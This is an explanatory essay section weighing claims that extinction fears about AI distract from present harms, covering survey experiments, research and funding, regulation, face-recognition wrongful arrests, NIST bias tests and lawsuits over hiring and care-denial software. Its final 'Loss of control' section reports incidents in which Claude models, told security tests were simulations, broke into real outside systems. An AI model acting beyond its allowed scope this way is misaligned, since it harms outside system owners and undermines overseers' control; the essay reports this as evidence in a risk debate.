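Buolamwini challenges frightened companies to hold back their products. Their failure to do so does not show that the danger is unreal, although critics often infer from it that the companies are lying and have invented the danger. A tobacco company's lies about cancer did not change what cigarettes do to lungs, and an AI company that exaggerates its fears to impress investors does not change what its systems will eventually do. Brauner and Chan add that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for the industry, so corporate motives explain only some of the signatures.

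Competition may also explain the companies' behavior. An executive may fear the technology and still think that stopping alone would hand the market to a less careful rival. Swoboda and colleagues take the laboratories' failure to pause in 2023 as a sign that companies won't restrain themselves when the stakes are higher.

In her excerpt for MIT Technology Review, Buolamwini says that the companies could show "a genuine commitment to safeguarding humanity". She is challenging their conduct, and she never says that insincerity disproves the risk. If competition stops them from meeting the challenge, that strengthens what she told Altman about governments, because a company that can't stop on its own needs a rule that also stops its rivals.

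### Joining the two concerns

Several writers want to address both concerns while keeping them distinct. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, a 2023 paper by Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, recommends separating the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk. This would help in assessing Buolamwini's chapter, because whether Anthropic's funding crowds out work on bias is a political question, and the answer has no bearing on whether advanced AI can escape human control.

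AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* sets similar priorities. The organization takes long-term risks seriously, but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus and concentrates its own work on the present and near future. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looks for problems shared by research on AI ethics and AI safety. It finds that ethics papers mainly study bias, fairness and the effects of deployed systems, while only safety papers use the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. It also finds that the two communities could work together where the risks they study and the remedies they propose overlap.

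The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 paper on two types of existential risk comes closest to connecting the harms Buolamwini writes about with traditional existential risk. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic institutions until a further shock causes a collapse that humanity can't reverse. Swoboda and colleagues cite a RAND researcher's similar suggestion that AI could cause a slow-moving disaster by making existing problems worse. They accept that ordinary human failings could produce serious risks of this kind, but they don't accept that this makes research on superintelligence unnecessary.

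The concept of accumulative risk brings some present harms into the debate without changing what "existential" means. It is also a stricter standard than the one implied by Buolamwini's phrase about AI killing people slowly. Thousands of unjust denials of care would be a terrible wrong, but they would threaten humanity's future only if they and other failures together destroyed the institutions that could correct them. Enough deepfakes to leave voters unable to agree on basic facts would be more likely to contribute to such a collapse than a biased tenant-screening program.

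In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for an order to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity. Buolamwini had asked companies that feared their products to hold them back voluntarily, whereas the plaintiffs want a judge to require it.

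## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Buolamwini and her critics disagree about whether worry about extinction takes anything away from the people AI already harms, and about how well researchers, courts and companies have documented each kind of danger. Evidence can partly settle both questions.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the most direct test of the distraction argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The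 researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

In the experiments, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about catastrophe raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Its perceived capability of causing immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen.

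One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A rough calculation from its p-value rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so a large effect on readers looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

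Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of coverage. The participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

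Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for organizations that want the public to act on AI, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. Their finding gives groups that fear catastrophe a reason to talk about present harms, though not necessarily about false arrests or refused housing.

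### Researchers and money

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI ethics, AI safety or both from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords, they classed 2,959 as purely ethics, 2,874 as purely safety and 609 as mixed. If the two concerns competed for researchers, work on ethics might have shrunk as work on safety grew. The similar totals are no sign that this has happened, but two of the conferences were devoted largely to ethics, so the sample can't show the balance across the whole field.

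Their main finding is that the two communities rarely work together. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. They also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. But the share was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random, which weakens that conclusion. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had published work that matched both sets of keywords.

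Separation between two groups also does not mean that one is displacing the other, since both can grow without ever meeting. Groups that work closely together can still compete for the same grant.

Money is harder to trace. Buolamwini's comparison with Anthropic's funding doesn't help much, because that money was invested in a business, and there is little reason to think the investors would otherwise have spent it on the excoded.

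Charitable grants are a fairer test. In November 2023, less than six months after the Statement on AI Risk, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, democracy and workers. Funders had not abandoned present harms, but nobody knows what they would have pledged without the talk of extinction. A proper test would follow the same funders for several years and check whether those that took up catastrophic risk cut their other AI grants.

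### Governments and their priorities

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with societal harms as part of its work. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This looks at first like a clear case of displacement.

The risks that ministers listed in place of bias were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not extinction. Fraud and child sexual abuse already have many victims, but the excoded still lost some official attention. The announcement came days after the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing declaration. The timing suggests that security and relations with Washington mattered more than longtermism, though it doesn't prove a motive.

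In the United States, the same political decisions have at times helped or hurt both causes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and told agencies to address algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. That summer Congress considered a ten-year suspension of state AI laws, a measure Buolamwini had warned against. It threatened laws on both catastrophic risk and discrimination. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

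State laws on catastrophic risk have nevertheless fared better than rules against discrimination. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

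In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, covering decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care. Legislators later delayed its start from February to June 2026. The European Union's AI Act was due to apply its duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit software, from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

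Who has to comply is probably a better explanation than fear of extinction. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a few very large companies and mostly require documents and reports. Colorado's law, as passed, reached thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, many of whom had reason to complain about the cost. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Neither delay depended on anyone believing that AI might end humanity.

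Lobbyists can still use existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. They think talk of existential risk could also do so if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist and explicitly plays down present harms. This is close to Buolamwini's complaint, and a researcher could look for it in the record of a particular bill, but the British and American cases don't provide such a record.

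### False arrests

Face recognition has produced some of the best-documented cases of people Buolamwini would call excoded. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (April 2026), by Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), names fourteen people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. By June the count was fifteen, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

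A case in Kentucky appears to bring the number of known cases to at least sixteen, because Kentucky is not on the ACLU's list of states with known cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure of at least nine as of March 2026. The AI Incident Database includes Francisco Arteaga, who is not on the ACLU's April list. New Jersey held him for four years after what the database describes as a misidentification. The total depends on which cases a compiler knows about and is willing to call wrongful.

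All these figures are minimums. The database summarizes a Washington Post investigation, which found that Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7 percent of the defendants learned that police had used the technology. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it, and nobody knows how many of the 186 arrests were mistakes. No one can calculate an error rate from the sixteen cases without such figures for the whole country.

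Porcha Woodruff's case shows that a legal claim over a mistaken arrest can fail even when the mistake is undisputed. After a carjacking, Detroit police ran gas station video through face recognition software and put an old photograph of Woodruff in a lineup, where the victim picked her out. In February 2023, officers arrested her at home as she was getting children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail. The police later admitted she was the wrong suspect.

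Woodruff sued the officer who prepared the arrest warrant. Judge Judith Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not immediately known of evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

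The Kentucky case has gone better for the plaintiff so far. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the suit continue but does not decide whether the detective is liable.

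A lineup can appear to corroborate a face recognition match while adding little real evidence. The software searches for people who look like the culprit, so an innocent person it selects will often resemble the culprit more than the other people in the lineup do. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. Indiana now has a law similar to the lineup rule that Detroit accepted in the Williams settlement.

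Other cases have ended in settlements or are still allegations. A Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Quran Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges that North Dakota police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause without other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

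When Woodruff sued in 2023, the ACLU noted that all six people known to have reported such arrests were Black. Most people on the 2026 list are also Black, but some are white. The pattern fits Buolamwini's claim that marginalized people are at greater risk, but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the software. If police run more searches for Black suspects, even a system that is equally accurate for everyone will falsely match more Black people.

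### Government tests of face recognition

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms wrongly matched different people more often if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white, often 10 to 100 times more, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces.

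Police usually search for one face among many, and when NIST tested that kind of search, it found more false positives for African American women. But some algorithms did not have large gaps between groups, and the fairest were also among the most accurate. None of the photographs came from surveillance video, so the test doesn't measure how well the software handles grainy images from a shop's camera.

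The gaps have not disappeared. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from a more recent test that searched border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people. In one example, the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. In another, it was about 19 times higher for West African women. In a third, the rates differed by no more than a factor of three.

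NIST warns against applying these ratios to other databases, because a group with more photographs in a database has more chances of a false match. This effect may explain a little of the gap for East Asian women, who outnumbered East European women by more than three to one, but it can't explain the gap for West African women, who were outnumbered by East European women.

Better photography would not eliminate false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can make software miss a true match, but false matches occur even between excellent photographs of people who look alike. One possible cause is a lack of faces from some groups in the training data.

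Face recognition has become much more accurate. In slides for a talk, Grother, who led NIST's 2019 study, describes broad and lasting gains and warns about using old algorithms. But even a good algorithm can mislead investigators. For police investigations, NIST considers it appropriate to rank the most similar faces without requiring a minimum score, and to have a person judge them. If the culprit isn't in the database, such a search can put an innocent person at the top of the list, and whether that leads to an arrest depends on the detective.

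### Hiring and health care

Outside policing, some of the largest claims are still in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, alleges that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged forty or over could join. The judge did not find that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

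In that case, Workday said 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software during the relevant period. This figure shows how many people an unfair tool could affect, but not how many applications an AI feature influenced or how many of those rejections were unfair.

Families of elderly patients are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays, overriding doctors' judgment. They say patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent appealed. Those who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so their success rate does not mean that 90 percent of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed others, including breach of contract, to continue.

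There is much stronger evidence that the hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, because researchers could compare its scores with the patients' health records. Mobley and the families suing UnitedHealth need similar records from the companies. Until they get them, their suits are evidence that harm on the scale they allege is a serious possibility, but not proof of it.

### Loss of control

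The evidence on loss of control has also changed since Buolamwini wrote her book. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models that had been told their security tests were simulations broke into real outside systems during the tests.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

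These findings make the hazard less hypothetical. A model that can work longer without help can do more damage before anyone notices, and the incidents show that developers don't always keep a model's actions inside a test.

Neither finding gives the probability of extinction that the expected-harm reply depends on. The four incidents happened in tests where the task was to break into computers, and the count means little without the number of similar tests that ended without an incident. METR's measure shows what models can do, not what they would try to do. To cause extinction, a model or its users would also have to evade people's efforts to stop them and gain the means to kill on an enormous scale. Nobody has observed that whole sequence, so its frequency cannot be calculated from past cases. Police departments could make the rate of false arrests much easier to estimate by releasing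 their search records, but estimates of extinction risk will still depend on judgments about events that have never occurred.
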